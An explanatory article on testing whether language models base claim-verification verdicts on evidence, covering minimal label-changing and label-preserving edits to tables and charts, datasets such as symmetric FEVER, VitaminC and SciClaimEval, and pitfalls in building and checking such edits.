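# Testing whether language models follow the evidence by making small edits to tables and charts

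## What evidence edits are and why they are used

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence, such as a passage of text, a table of results or a chart, supports a statement. Language models can do this quickly, and researchers hope to use them to check facts and help reviewers of scientific papers. But a model can give the right answer without using the evidence. The fact may have been in its training data, or the statement may be worded the way true statements usually are. Evidence edits test for this. A tester makes a small change to the evidence, leaves the statement as it was, and checks whether the model's answer changes when it should and stays the same when it should.

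Suppose a paper reports the scores of three methods:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 71 |
| B | 64 |
| C | 58 |

A model receives this table with the sentence "A scores higher than B" and answers "supported", which is correct. The tester then swaps the names A and B and leaves the numbers in place, so that B now has 71 and A has 64. The sentence is the same, but the correct answer is now "refuted". A model that compares the two scores will get this right. Another model may have answered "supported" because A is the new method in the paper, and papers usually report that the new method wins. A is still the new method after the swap, so this model answers "supported" again.

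The *claim* is the sentence being judged, and the *evidence* is the table, chart or text it is judged against. The *label* is the correct answer for a claim and its evidence, such as supported or refuted; some datasets have a third label for evidence that is not enough to decide. The *verdict* is the model's answer, right or wrong. A model's *prior* is the answer it would give from its training or the claim's wording, without using the evidence. Priors are often right, which makes it hard to detect when a model relies on them. For example, the model that compares scores and the model that assumes new methods are better give the same verdict on the original table.

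A *minimal edit* changes one element of the evidence and leaves everything else, including the claim, the same. Exchanging A and B is a *label-changing edit* because it changes the correct answer. Testers also overwrite values and mirror curves, among other things. Lowering C's score from 58 to 55 is a *label-preserving edit* because the claim does not concern C. A tester needs both kinds because a model that changed its verdict after any edit would do very well on label-changing edits alone. A system can also do better on one kind than the other. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports that an agent that gathers text before it answers passed 92% of the tests in which the evidence was reworded but kept its meaning, and only 69% of those in which the meaning changed.

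### Why accuracy is not enough

Ordinary accuracy, the share of items on which a model's verdict matches the label, cannot distinguish a model that reads the evidence from one that guesses well, because both can get the same score. FEVER, for example, is a dataset of 185,445 claims with evidence from Wikipedia. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that the language model RoBERTa labeled FEVER claims as supported or refuted with 92% accuracy when trained with the evidence and 79% when trained on the claims alone. A score of 80% on this task therefore gives little indication of whether a model reads anything besides the claim.

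The 79% is a *claim-only baseline*, the accuracy of a model that sees the claim without the evidence. Such baselines drew wide attention in 2018 in a related task, natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The premise corresponds to the evidence and the hypothesis to the claim. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On six of them, it beat always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

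Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got a similar 67% on SNLI with a classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. They traced this accuracy to how people had written the hypotheses. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To write the false sentence quickly, they often added a negation or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For the true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The example in their instructions made the same substitution, which probably gave them the idea. When Gururangan and colleagues kept only the test items that their classifier got wrong, the accuracy of the best of three systems that read both the caption and the hypothesis dropped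 from 86.5% to 72.7%.

Machine-written claims have the same defect. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on the hypotheses in SNLI correctly labelled 82% to 88% of hypotheses written by GPT-4, again without the premises. Tests with images have a similar problem. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five recent models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5, correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, which requires expert knowledge, without seeing the images. Benchmarks can avoid this problem. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 percentage points, even on the easiest form of the questions.

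A high claim-only baseline is a warning about the dataset, because it shows that a model *could* do well without the evidence. It doesn't show whether a given model does so, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also stresses. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They picked items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model already got right, since these were the most likely to contain giveaway wording. Then they rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed, and left the giveaway sentence alone. There were 600 such items, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset. A RoBERTa model trained on the original data, giveaways included, gave the new label on about three quarters of the items from the related dataset. On SNLI, it did so for 76% to 90% of items in five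 of the six directions of change, but for only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "implied".

So this model mostly used the context, although its training data would have let it manage without it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and found that whether models use the context depends on the task and the data. A low score from a claim-only model doesn't guarantee that a model given both claim and evidence uses the evidence properly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a dataset can contain trivial patterns that appear only when the claim and evidence are combined. To learn how a particular model uses its evidence, a tester has to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

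### Pairs that a guesser cannot win

Consider a model that ignores the evidence, and give it the same claim with two pieces of evidence, one that supports the claim and one that refutes it. The model's input is in effect the same both times, so its verdict is too. The labels are opposite, so exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Over many such pairs its accuracy is 50%, however well it did on an ordinary test, and it never gets both halves of a pair right. (A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would get both right a quarter of the time.)

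Researchers on visual question answering built datasets on this principle before the 2018 results on language inference. In the first VQA dataset, people wrote questions while looking at the photograph and tended to ask about things they could see, so answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87%. *Yin and Yang* (2015) used yes/no questions about clipart and added, for nearly every question, a closely related scene with the opposite answer. Nobody could edit photographs finely enough at the time, so Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, searched for a second photograph instead. Workers saw a question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer.

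The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. Systems trained on the old data did worse on the new data. The best of three fell from 60% to 54%, and a model that saw only the questions fell from 48% to 41%. The two photographs paired for a question only roughly approximate a minimal edit, since they differ in many ways besides the one the question asks about. Workers also found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the second image turned out to have the same answer as the first. Minimal edits are much easier to make in a table, where anyone can swap two names without changing anything else.

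### Symmetric FEVER

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced a balanced test for fact checking in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. They first measured how well models could predict FEVER's three labels from the claims alone. The language model BERT reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving one label, and the leading system that used the evidence was only about 8 points ahead of BERT. FEVER's annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, which left patterns in the wording. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. World knowledge seems to explain less of the claim-only accuracy, because a claim-only classifier that started from random word representations still scored 54.1%, against 57.3% with pretrained ones.

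Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which the claim is useless on its own. One of their items starts from the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a Wikipedia sentence that describes Roth as an English actor and director. They wrote a second claim, that Roth is American, and a second version of the evidence that agrees with it. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four items, two supported and two refuted. The same construction works on the three-row table:

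| | Original table (A 71, B 64) | After the swap (B 71, A 64) |
|---|---|---|
| "A scores higher than B" | supported | refuted |
| "B scores higher than A" | refuted | supported |

Each claim has each label once, and so does each table. No word in either can therefore predict the label by itself.

The 239 original pairs, 99 supported and 140 refuted, yielded a set of 956. The leading system had scored 81.8% on the ordinary supported and refuted items of FEVER, but it scored 58.7% on the newly written pairs. BERT dropped from 86.2% to 58.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Bad labels probably don't explain the drop, because two people who checked a sample of 285 items agreed with the intended label on 94% of them. The paper conjectures that the drop comes from giveaway phrases in the training data, but many of the new pairs also state things that are false in the real world. A model that remembered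 that Tim Roth is English would get some of them wrong even if it had learned no giveaway phrases. The test shows that the models relied heavily on priors of some kind, but it doesn't show which kind.

### Contrast sets and VitaminC

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that people who build datasets also make slightly altered versions of their test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. The original and its altered versions form a *contrast set*. The idea is old, and Gardner and colleagues compare it with minimal pairs in linguistics, which are pairs of words that differ by a single sound and mean different things. They made contrast sets for ten datasets. For most of these, each edit took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits.

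The models did much worse on the altered items. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, RoBERTa's score fell from 86.1% on the original test to 71.1% on the altered items, and it got every item right in only 59% of the sets. On NLVR2, where the model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs, the score fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and only 30.1% of sets were entirely right. The altered items were not much harder for people. The researchers took the test themselves on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. They caution that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model is wrong somewhere near the original item, but a pass does not show that it is right about every nearby item, because nobody can write them all out.

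Depending on the dataset, a contrast set may alter the question, the claim, the passage or the picture. VitaminC alters only the evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, noticed that Wikipedia's editors change evidence all the time as they update articles. For example, when an editor updates an article to show that Prius sales have passed five million, the claim that Toyota has sold fewer than five million of them changes from supported to refuted.

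A classifier searched about 200 million revisions for sentences in which a fact had probably changed. Annotators checked 304,671 of these sentences and found a real factual change in 107,056. For each change, they wrote two claims where possible, one true only before the revision and one true only after it. This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 came from FEVER items whose evidence annotators had rewritten by hand, as in the symmetric test set.

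The main result is that a model trained on FEVER alone changed its verdict in only 56% of the cases where the evidence had changed sides, compared with 86% when VitaminC was added to its training. A larger model went from 65% to 91%. Real revisions were harder than hand-written ones. The larger model, trained on FEVER alone, scored 59% on real revisions and 84% on hand-written ones. One reason may be that real revisions are often about numbers. They are also less tidy than minimal edits. For example, an update to the Prius article changes the sales, the share of the company's total and the date at once.

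VitaminC is still used as training data, for example for the fact-checking system in *R2VC* (2026). Models still often keep their first answers when a passage contradicts them. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), three open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families answered questions next to a passage that contradicted the known facts. The passage changed the answer on 46%, 54% and 42% of items. The models were not told to trust the passage, so these figures are not directly comparable with VitaminC's. Tables produce a similar effect, and *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) finds that it is smaller in stronger models but still present.

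### Editing the evidence instead of the claim

A tester can also create a refuted item by leaving the table alone and rewriting the claim. If the table shows A scoring higher than B, then "A does not score higher than B" is false. This is less work than altering a chart, and most datasets have done it this way. But a model can then label both the original and rewritten claims correctly without looking at the table, by answering "supported" to the plain sentence and "refuted" to the one with "not" in it. If the tester instead swaps the names in the table, the claim is identical in both items, so the model can't use its wording to tell them apart.

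Rewriting the claim more carefully helps only in part. Changing "A scores higher than B" to "B scores higher than A" keeps the same words, so a search for giveaway words would find nothing. But if A is the paper's new method, a reader familiar with such papers would still guess that the new sentence is false, because papers usually report that their own method does better.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had some workers revise the hypotheses of SNLI items and keep the premises, while others did the reverse for the same items. The accuracy of BERT trained on the original pairs fell by more than 30 points on the pairs with revised premises. The two kinds of revision together also removed most of the cues that let a model guess the label from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only classifier was right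 on 69% of the original data, but one trained on the hypotheses of the combined set did little better than random guessing.

For scientific tables and figures, the change came later. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciClaimEval*, observe that earlier datasets created refuted items by altering the claims, often by inserting a word such as "not". Their annotators took sentences from 180 published papers, kept those that the paper's table or figure clearly supported, and altered the table or figure instead. This removes the cue in the wording and keeps every claim as a scientist wrote it. However, for 88 of the 876 supported claims, the annotators found no alteration that was both logical and challenging.

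Even when the claims are identical, an edit can leave marks on the evidence that let a model answer by detecting the edit. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) documents an extreme case, a benchmark that made some questions unanswerable by masking parts of their images. A classifier given only the images separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones perfectly. The four-way design of symmetric FEVER protects against this because the edited evidence supports one claim and refutes the other.

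The pairing can also reveal the answer. In *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a competition on their dataset, in which each claim came with two versions of its evidence. The six top-ranked systems used this pairing, typically by giving the two versions opposite labels. The best of them got both versions right for 98.1% of claims, compared with 73.8% for the best system that judged each version on its own. A model under test should therefore judge each version without access to the other.

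## Making the edit: swaps, flips and changed values

To edit an item, a tester finds the part of the table or chart that the claim depends on and changes it, for example by swapping two names. The tester then works out the correct answer for the edited version. Finally, someone who has not seen that answer judges the claim against the edited version.

Ho and colleagues had 11 annotators do this for their dataset SciClaimEval. Each annotator saw a claim, the table or figure it mentions, and the sentences just before it in the paper. Claims with words such as "large margin" or "competitive" did not qualify, because those words have no clear threshold and annotators could not tell whether the numbers, original or edited, justified them.

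The annotators chose each edit from a list. The 788 edited items break down as follows:

| Evidence | Operation | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Change the contents of one or more cells | 309 |
| Table | Swap the names of rows or columns | 164 |
| Table | Add or remove rows or columns | 14 |
| Table | Other | 5 |
| Figure | Swap names in the legend | 103 |
| Figure | Flip a graph or part of it | 40 |
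| Figure | Swap category names | 36 |
| Figure | Exchange graphs from the same paper | 19 |
| Figure | Other, such as changing bar heights or adding points | 98 |

*HallusionBench* (2023), a test for models that read images, already used some of these operations. It pairs pictures, including tables, with versions that people edited by hand. The edits include flipping, reversing an order, masking, and changing text, objects or colors, according to *Revisit What You See* (2025).

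### Finding what the claim depends on

In the table of three methods (A 71, B 64, C 58), the claim "A scores higher than B" depends on two scores and the names beside them, while "C scores lowest" depends on all three scores. Editing a cell that a claim doesn't depend on cannot change its label.

Real tables have more rows, and people don't always agree on which ones matter. For *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (2021), Gupta, Bhat and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark the relevant rows of Wikipedia infoboxes, the summary tables at the side of articles. At least three of five workers marked the same rows in 82.4% of cases.

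Identifying the relevant rows exposed many more errors. A model based on RoBERTa responded wrongly in only 4% to 5% of cases on average when the researchers deleted rows at random, but in about 54% when they deleted relevant rows, mostly by keeping its verdict although the table no longer settled the claim. Random deletions usually removed a row that had no bearing on the claim. Also, a tester who doesn't know whether a row mattered has to accept both an unchanged verdict and a switch to "not enough evidence", which leaves many errors uncounted.

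A claim about a chart depends on the labels and axes as well as the plotted data. In a bar chart with several series, for example, a reader uses the legend and category names to find a bar, then uses the vertical axis to turn its height into a number. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, edited each of these separately. They swapped two names in the legend, swapped two category names, moved the top of the bar by one tick, or changed the scale of the axis. Any of the four edits can change the number that a careful reader would report.

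### Swapping names and changing values in a table

A *category swap* exchanges two names and leaves the values in place, while a value edit changes a value and keeps the names where they are. The table below shows how three edits to the scores of A, B and C affect four claims that are true of the original.

| Claim | Swap the names A and B | Change A from 71 to 60 | Change A from 71 to 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
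| A scores higher than B | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| C scores lowest | supported | supported | refuted |
| A and B differ by 7 points | supported | refuted | supported |
| The top score is 71 | supported | refuted | refuted |

The swap makes the claim that A scores higher than B false. It does not affect claims about C's rank, claims that treat A and B alike, or claims about the scores that name no method. A claim that mentions only one of the swapped names may or may not stay true. "A scores higher than C" is still true, because A's new score of 64 is above C's 58, but "A scores 13 points more than C" is now false.

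A swap adds no new numbers to the table, so every score stays as plausible as it was. Changing a value gives the tester more control but needs more care. Changing A's score to either 60 or 57 puts A below B, but 57 also puts A below C and happens to restore the gap of 7 points. A tester who uses the same edited table for several claims has to work out the label for each claim.

One way to keep a changed value plausible is to borrow it from a similar table. Gupta and colleagues gave the album *Breakfast in America*, which lasts 46 minutes, the 125-minute length of the film *Bridesmaids*. A claim that the album lasts 46 minutes would then be false. But their automatic procedure moved each claim to the other table along with the value, so the claim's label stayed the same. Three annotators made the edits that reversed labels by hand.

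A tester can also add or remove table rows. Adding a method D with a score of 80 refutes "A scores highest" without changing any existing number. Removing a row is riskier, because the claim may depend on that row.

### Swapping names in a chart

A chart can have names along an axis and in the legend. Suppose a line chart shows the yearly sales of two firms, with the years along the bottom and the firms in the legend. Exchanging the firms' names changes which firm each line represents in every year. If the first firm overtook the second in 2021, the edited chart shows the second overtaking the first. The claim that the lines cross in 2021 is still true. Exchanging two years on the axis instead would affect both firms, but only in those two years. It would also leave the years out of order, which a reader would notice, so category swaps work better with unordered names such as methods or countries.

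To swap a legend, the tester must exchange only the names and leave the colors in place. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a swap from a reordering, in which each name moves with its color. A reordered legend looks different, but every line keeps its name. *VisAudit* (2026) gives rules for making legend swaps in plotting code, and warns that another change can cancel the first and make the chart truthful again. Under these rules, the editor declines to make the swap if the chart has fewer than two named series.

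A claim that identifies a series by color, such as "the red line is highest", remains true when the names change, but a claim that uses a name, such as "firm A is highest", may become false. Zhang and colleagues rewrite questions that refer to a series by its appearance so that they still ask about the same series after a swap. A tester who wants to use the same claim before and after the swap should pick one that uses the names.

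Swaps of this kind barely alter the picture. Ho and colleagues compared each edited figure with its original and found that legend and category swaps changed the image least, while flips and exchanged graphs changed it most. In one item that Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SciTrue*, swapping two legend entries altered just 0.3% of the pixels. Bao and colleagues rightly call such edits visually undetectable, since the edited chart is perfectly coherent. But a model can judge the claim without detecting the edit, because it only has to match the colors to the names in the legend it has been given.

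### Flipping a graph

A *graph flip* mirrors the plotted data and leaves the axes in place. Suppose a straight line rises from 20 in 2019 to 60 in 2023, on an axis that runs from 0 to 100. Its value in 2021 is 40.

Mirroring the line left to right makes it fall from 60 to 20. The first and last years swap values, and 2021, in the middle, stays at 40. Mirroring the line top to bottom changes every value *v* to 100 − *v*, so it falls from 80 to 40 and the 2021 value becomes 60.

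| Claim | Original (20 to 60) | Left to right (60 to 20) | Top to bottom (80 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value rose | supported | refuted | refuted |
| The value changed by 40 points | supported | supported | supported |
| The highest value was 60 | supported | supported | refuted |
| The 2021 value was above 50 | refuted | refuted | supported |

Both flips reverse the direction of the line and keep the size of the change. Like a category swap, the left-right flip keeps the same set of values, and it only reverses their order in time. The top-bottom flip creates new values, so it can also make a false claim true.

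Left-right and top-bottom flips affect different claims about a line chart. If one line is above another in every year, it stays above after a left-right flip, but a top-bottom flip puts it below. If a line has a single peak, a left-right flip moves the peak to another year, unless it is in the middle, while a top-bottom flip turns the peak into a trough. A left-right flip doesn't change a curve that is symmetrical from left to right, so the tester needs a top-bottom flip or a different operation.

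The tester also has to decide where to place the mirror. In the example it is at 50, the middle of the axis. An image editor that selects only the line and flips it top to bottom would place the mirror at 40, the middle of the line. The line would then fall from 60 to 20, as it does after the left-right flip, and the 2021 value would not be above 50. The claim about 40 points also holds only on an evenly spaced axis. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, a top-bottom flip turns 20 into 5 and 60 into about 1.7.

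To flip a bar chart, the tester has to give each bar its new height and draw it from the baseline, because turning the bars upside down would leave them hanging from the top of the chart.

A tester can also change the axis. *Learning More from Less* (2026) includes an example in which the top of the vertical axis changes from 250 to 200. The effect on a claim depends on whether the bars are redrawn. If only the printed numbers change, every value shrinks by a fifth on an axis that starts at zero. The bars keep the same ranking, but claims about amounts become false. If plotting software redraws the bars to fit the new axis, the values stay the same, and only claims about the axis itself can be affected.

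### Redrawing the chart or editing its pixels

A tester who has the data and the plotting code can change a number and redraw the chart. A tester who has only a picture can edit it directly, which *ChartE³* (2026) calls end-to-end editing, or try to recover the code from it, which the paper calls code-mediated editing.

Swapping two names in a picture takes little more than cutting and pasting. Changing a value is harder, because a chart often shows it more than once. If a tester changes a pie slice's label from "30%" to "45%", that slice must grow and others must shrink. *ChartSync* (Yu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image-editing models on chart edits, some of which required such adjustments. A judge model scored the results out of 100. The best open model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, scored 62 for changing the text and only 14 for changing the shapes to match. Nano Banana Pro, the best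 model overall, scored 96 for text and 84 for shapes. It scored 90 for leaving the rest of the chart unchanged, so even its edits need checking.

Automatic measures of image similarity cannot confirm that the requested edit was made. *Charts Are Not Images* (2025) reports that edited charts often score high on these measures even though the model failed to make the requested change. This is expected, since an unchanged chart is very similar to the original.

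Yu and colleagues also tried a system that used GPT-5.5 to rebuild the plotting code from the picture, edit it and redraw the chart. It scored 93 for the text, but only 29 for the shapes and 37 for preserving everything else, because the redrawn chart lost much of the original's detail.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Chartographer*. Their system writes the data and the drawing code separately, compares the redrawn chart with the original, and revises it up to five times. People inspect the doubtful cases. For each accepted chart, a program generates ten versions with different data and computes the correct answer to the question from the new data. Of 462 questions, 440 passed the initial filter. Most of the excluded charts were very dense or had unusual designs. The researchers also audited all 98 redrawn charts from ChartMuseum, one of their three sources, and found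 only minor flaws. All 142 questions about these charts could still be answered. The repeated revisions and human review probably explain much of the difference from the GPT-5.5 system. The goal was also easier, since a redrawn chart only has to preserve what the question needs.

Redrawing a chart can itself change a model's score. Nine proprietary models averaged 59.2% on charts from scientific papers and 65.0% on redrawn versions with the same data. On ChartMuseum, five GPT models averaged 51.4% on the originals and 53.5% on the redrawn charts, and the advantage disappeared when Jiang and colleagues reduced the resolution. The redrawn charts were apparently easier to read because they were sharper. If a tester compares a blurry original with a chart that has been both edited and redrawn, the gain from redrawing can hide some of the drop caused by the edit. It is better to redraw both versions,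 so that they differ only in the edit.

### Faults that spoil an item

Mirroring the whole picture is the simplest way to flip a chart, but it leaves the trend unchanged because the axes flip along with the data. It also turns the text backwards. In the example of the rising line, the years would run from 2023 on the left to 2019 on the right. The line would slope down across the page, but the value would still rise over time, so labeling "The value rose" as refuted would be a mistake.

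Many tables and charts also contain numbers or marks that depend on the edited value. Suppose the three-row table has a fourth row with the average, 64.3. If A's score falls from 71 to 60, the average should fall to 60.7. If the tester leaves it at 64.3, the table contradicts itself, and even a model that detects the contradiction cannot determine which number is correct. Papers often print the best score in bold, so the bold must move from A's 60 to B's 64, which is now higher. In a chart, an error bar has to move with its bar. Gupta and colleagues took care to avoid contradictory tables but acknowledged that their automatic edits might have produced a few.

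The text around an edited table or chart may still state the old result. If the caption reads "A outperforms B", the input contains evidence for both answers. Passages supplied from the paper can cause the same problem. When Bao and colleagues added such passages for claims that needed context, the share of pairs their system got right fell from 92.2% to 84.3%. They attribute the drop to the passages, which still described the original evidence. A tester should therefore remove or rewrite any sentence that gives the old answer, and make the same change in the unedited version.

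Some edits change the relevant part of the evidence but leave the claim true. Bao and colleagues found an example when they reviewed their system's errors on SciClaimEval. The only edit had made a p-value more significant. The direction of the effect was the same, so the claim still held, but the dataset labeled it as refuted. They reported their three clearest cases to the organizers, who confirmed the problem.

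Ties are another source of bad labels. If A's score falls to 64, it equals B's, so "A scores higher than B" is false, but people may disagree on whether "A scores highest" is true. In a chart, two bars that differ by a pixel or two look tied to most readers, even if their values differ. The tester should leave a gap that people can see.

An edit can also leave the claim undecidable. If the tester deletes B's row, the table neither supports nor refutes "A scores higher than B". Renaming can have the same effect. One example in *Learning More from Less* changes a legend entry from "Optimal Influence Zone" to "Critical Influence Zone". This works for a question that asks for the name, but a claim about the Optimal Influence Zone would no longer refer to anything in the chart. Zhang and colleagues hide legends to see whether models decline to answer, which requires a third label. SciClaimEval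 has only two, supported and refuted, and its instructions are to edit the evidence so that it no longer supports the claim. An undecidable item would meet that instruction and still be labeled "refuted".

Finally, storing the two versions of each item in a fixed order can give away the answers, and shuffling them removes this clue. In SciClaimEval's development file, the version that supports the claim comes first in each pair. When Bao and colleagues showed a model both versions and asked which one supported the claim, it was right 97% of the time in this order and 82% with the order reversed.

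### Checking the new label

A tester who has the underlying data can often compute the new label with a program. But people have to check whether the answer can be read from the chart and whether the caption contradicts it, because a program can't. They should see only the claim and the edited evidence, since someone who knows that the answer is supposed to be "refuted" may look only for a reason to agree.

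Published checks suggest that wrong labels are fairly common in hand-made edits. The annotators who reversed labels for Gupta and colleagues cross-checked their work and found the labels 88.45% accurate in one set of 885 items and 86.57% accurate in another of 942. About one label in eight was wrong, and a model that read every table correctly would be marked wrong on those items.

For SciClaimEval, Ho and colleagues had two people independently judge each of 80 items. The two agreed on 39 of 45 items with tables (86.7%) and 32 of 35 with figures (91.4%). Measured against the dataset's labels, their average macro-F1 scores were 87.9 and 89.6. Macro-F1 is close to accuracy when the two labels are about equally common. These results don't show how many labels are wrong, since people also misread tables. To find out, someone would have to settle each disputed item. The sample is also small.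 In their overview of the competition on this dataset, Ho and colleagues report that they later removed some items after feedback from participants and further analysis, which reduced the total from 1,664 to 1,633.

In Yu and colleagues' study, three researchers with doctorates inspected all 935 edited charts together with the instructions and the code, and an item passed only if all three accepted it. They initially flagged 258 items (27.6%) and corrected them by rewording the instruction, changing the code or redrawing the chart. After these corrections and a final sampling step, 870 items remained. The reviewers agreed 95.4% of the time, which is higher than in SciClaimEval, but the task was different. They knew what each edit was meant to do and only had to decide whether it had succeeded. When Gardner and colleagues measured how well people did on contrast sets, they tested people who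 had not written the items.

Testers should also report the claims for which they found no suitable edit. In SciClaimEval, annotators found none for about 18% of the supported claims about figures, compared with 4% of those about tables. With those claims left out, the remaining claims about figures may not be typical of what papers say about their figures.

A record of each change makes later corrections easier. *TabPert* (2021) describes a table-editing tool that stores where each value came from and whether an annotator changed it by hand. If someone disputes a label, the tester can see what changed and rework the answer.

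## Adding edits that should leave the verdict alone

Suppose a model has memorized the three-row table of methods. It answers "supported" when the table matches the memorized version, because papers rarely misreport their own results, and "refuted" when anything in the table differs. If a tester swaps the names A and B, the model correctly answers "refuted" to the claim "A scores higher than B". If the tester instead lowers C's score from 58 to 55, the model gives the same answer, which is wrong because the claim doesn't involve C.

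On label-changing edits alone, this model has a perfect *follow rate*, the share of initially correct verdicts that move to the new label after such an edit. Label-preserving edits have the opposite weakness. A model that never looks at the table has a perfect *stability rate*, the share of initially correct verdicts that stay the same after a label-preserving edit. For claims that the original table supports, the two rates are:

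| Model | Follow rate | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the scores | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores the table | 0% | 100% |
| Rejects any table it does not recognize | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% |

### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models that uses both kinds of edit. The idea was adapted from software engineering, where a tester may not know a program's correct output but does know how the output should change when the input does. In an *invariance test*, the edit preserves the correct label, so the prediction should stay the same. In a *directional expectation test*, the edit should move the prediction in a known direction or to a known label.

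One example uses pairs of questions from Quora, where a model decides whether the two questions ask the same thing. Replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions should leave the answer the same, but replacing it in only one means they are no longer duplicates. BERT failed 11.8% of the tests that changed both questions and 35.1% of those that changed one. RoBERTa failed 9.4% and 30.1%. Both models had about 91% accuracy on the ordinary test data. They failed more often when the answer should have changed, which the invariance tests, where both questions change, would not have shown on their own.

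A system can change its verdict after an edit that should not matter and also respond wrongly to one that should. When Ribeiro and colleagues switched the names of places in tweets, Google's commercial sentiment-rating tool changed its prediction for 20.8% of the tweets. When they added a negative phrase such as "You are lame", the rating became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that CheckList's paired tests check how two outputs relate, not whether either is correct. Testers can therefore use unlabeled data, but a model that is wrong both before and after a label-preserving edit passes. The stability rate avoids this problem by counting only items that the model judged correctly before the edit.

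### Too sensitive and too invariant

Research on image classifiers helps explain why a model can have both faults. Researchers had known for years that a change too small for people to notice could make a classifier change its answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite failure, in which the answer stays the same even though the image's content changes. They call a change *semantic* if it alters the label given by an "oracle", such as a human judge, and a *nuisance* if it doesn't. These correspond to label-changing and label-preserving edits.

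Jacobsen and colleagues used a classifier that can run backwards, from its internal state to an image. They combined the part of the state that determines the answer for one image with the rest of the state for another, and computed the image that this combination represents. It looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 categories. They attribute much of this to the standard training objective, which encourages a classifier to find features that predict the label but doesn't require it to use every relevant feature. The same could happen to a model trained on claims whose wording usually reveals the label, since it can do well in training without learning to use the table.

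Training a model to ignore edits that shouldn't matter can also make it ignore edits that should. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers of handwritten digits trained to keep their answers after any small change to the pixels. But a small change can also turn one digit into another. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to give the original label after any change within a set limit. When the researchers altered images by hand within that limit, trying to change the digit, the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images. A developer who tests only for stability could therefore choose a model that ignores changes it should respond to.

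The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether the verdict should change. Tramèr and colleagues show two alterations of a goldfinch photograph that are equally large pixel by pixel. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, while the other adds noise but leaves the bird easy to recognize. Similarly, swapping a chart's legend entries can reverse the answer while barely changing the image. A new color scheme can change the image far more without affecting any claim that doesn't mention color.

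### Matching the controls

A label-preserving edit is most useful as a control when it closely resembles the label-changing edit. If the label-changing edit swaps the names A and B, lowering C's score is a weak control because it changes a number in a different row. A better control swaps the two whole rows, so each name keeps its score. The table below shows the first two rows after each edit, with C left in third place.

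| Version | First row | Second row | "A scores higher than B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A 71 | B 64 | supported |
| Names swapped | B 71 | A 64 | refuted |
| Whole rows swapped | B 64 | A 71 | supported |
| Scores swapped | A 64 | B 71 | refuted |

Swapping the names and swapping whole rows put the names in the same new order, so a model can't tell these two versions apart without using the scores. A model that assumes the method in the top row is best, as it would be in a sorted table, correctly rejects the claim after the name swap but wrongly rejects it after the row swap. With a further version that swaps only the scores, each order of the names appears once with each label, and so does each order of the scores. A model that uses only one of these orders therefore gets half the verdicts right.

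The control for a legend swap is to reorder the legend while keeping each name with its color. For a swap of category names in a bar chart, the tester can move each bar along with its name.

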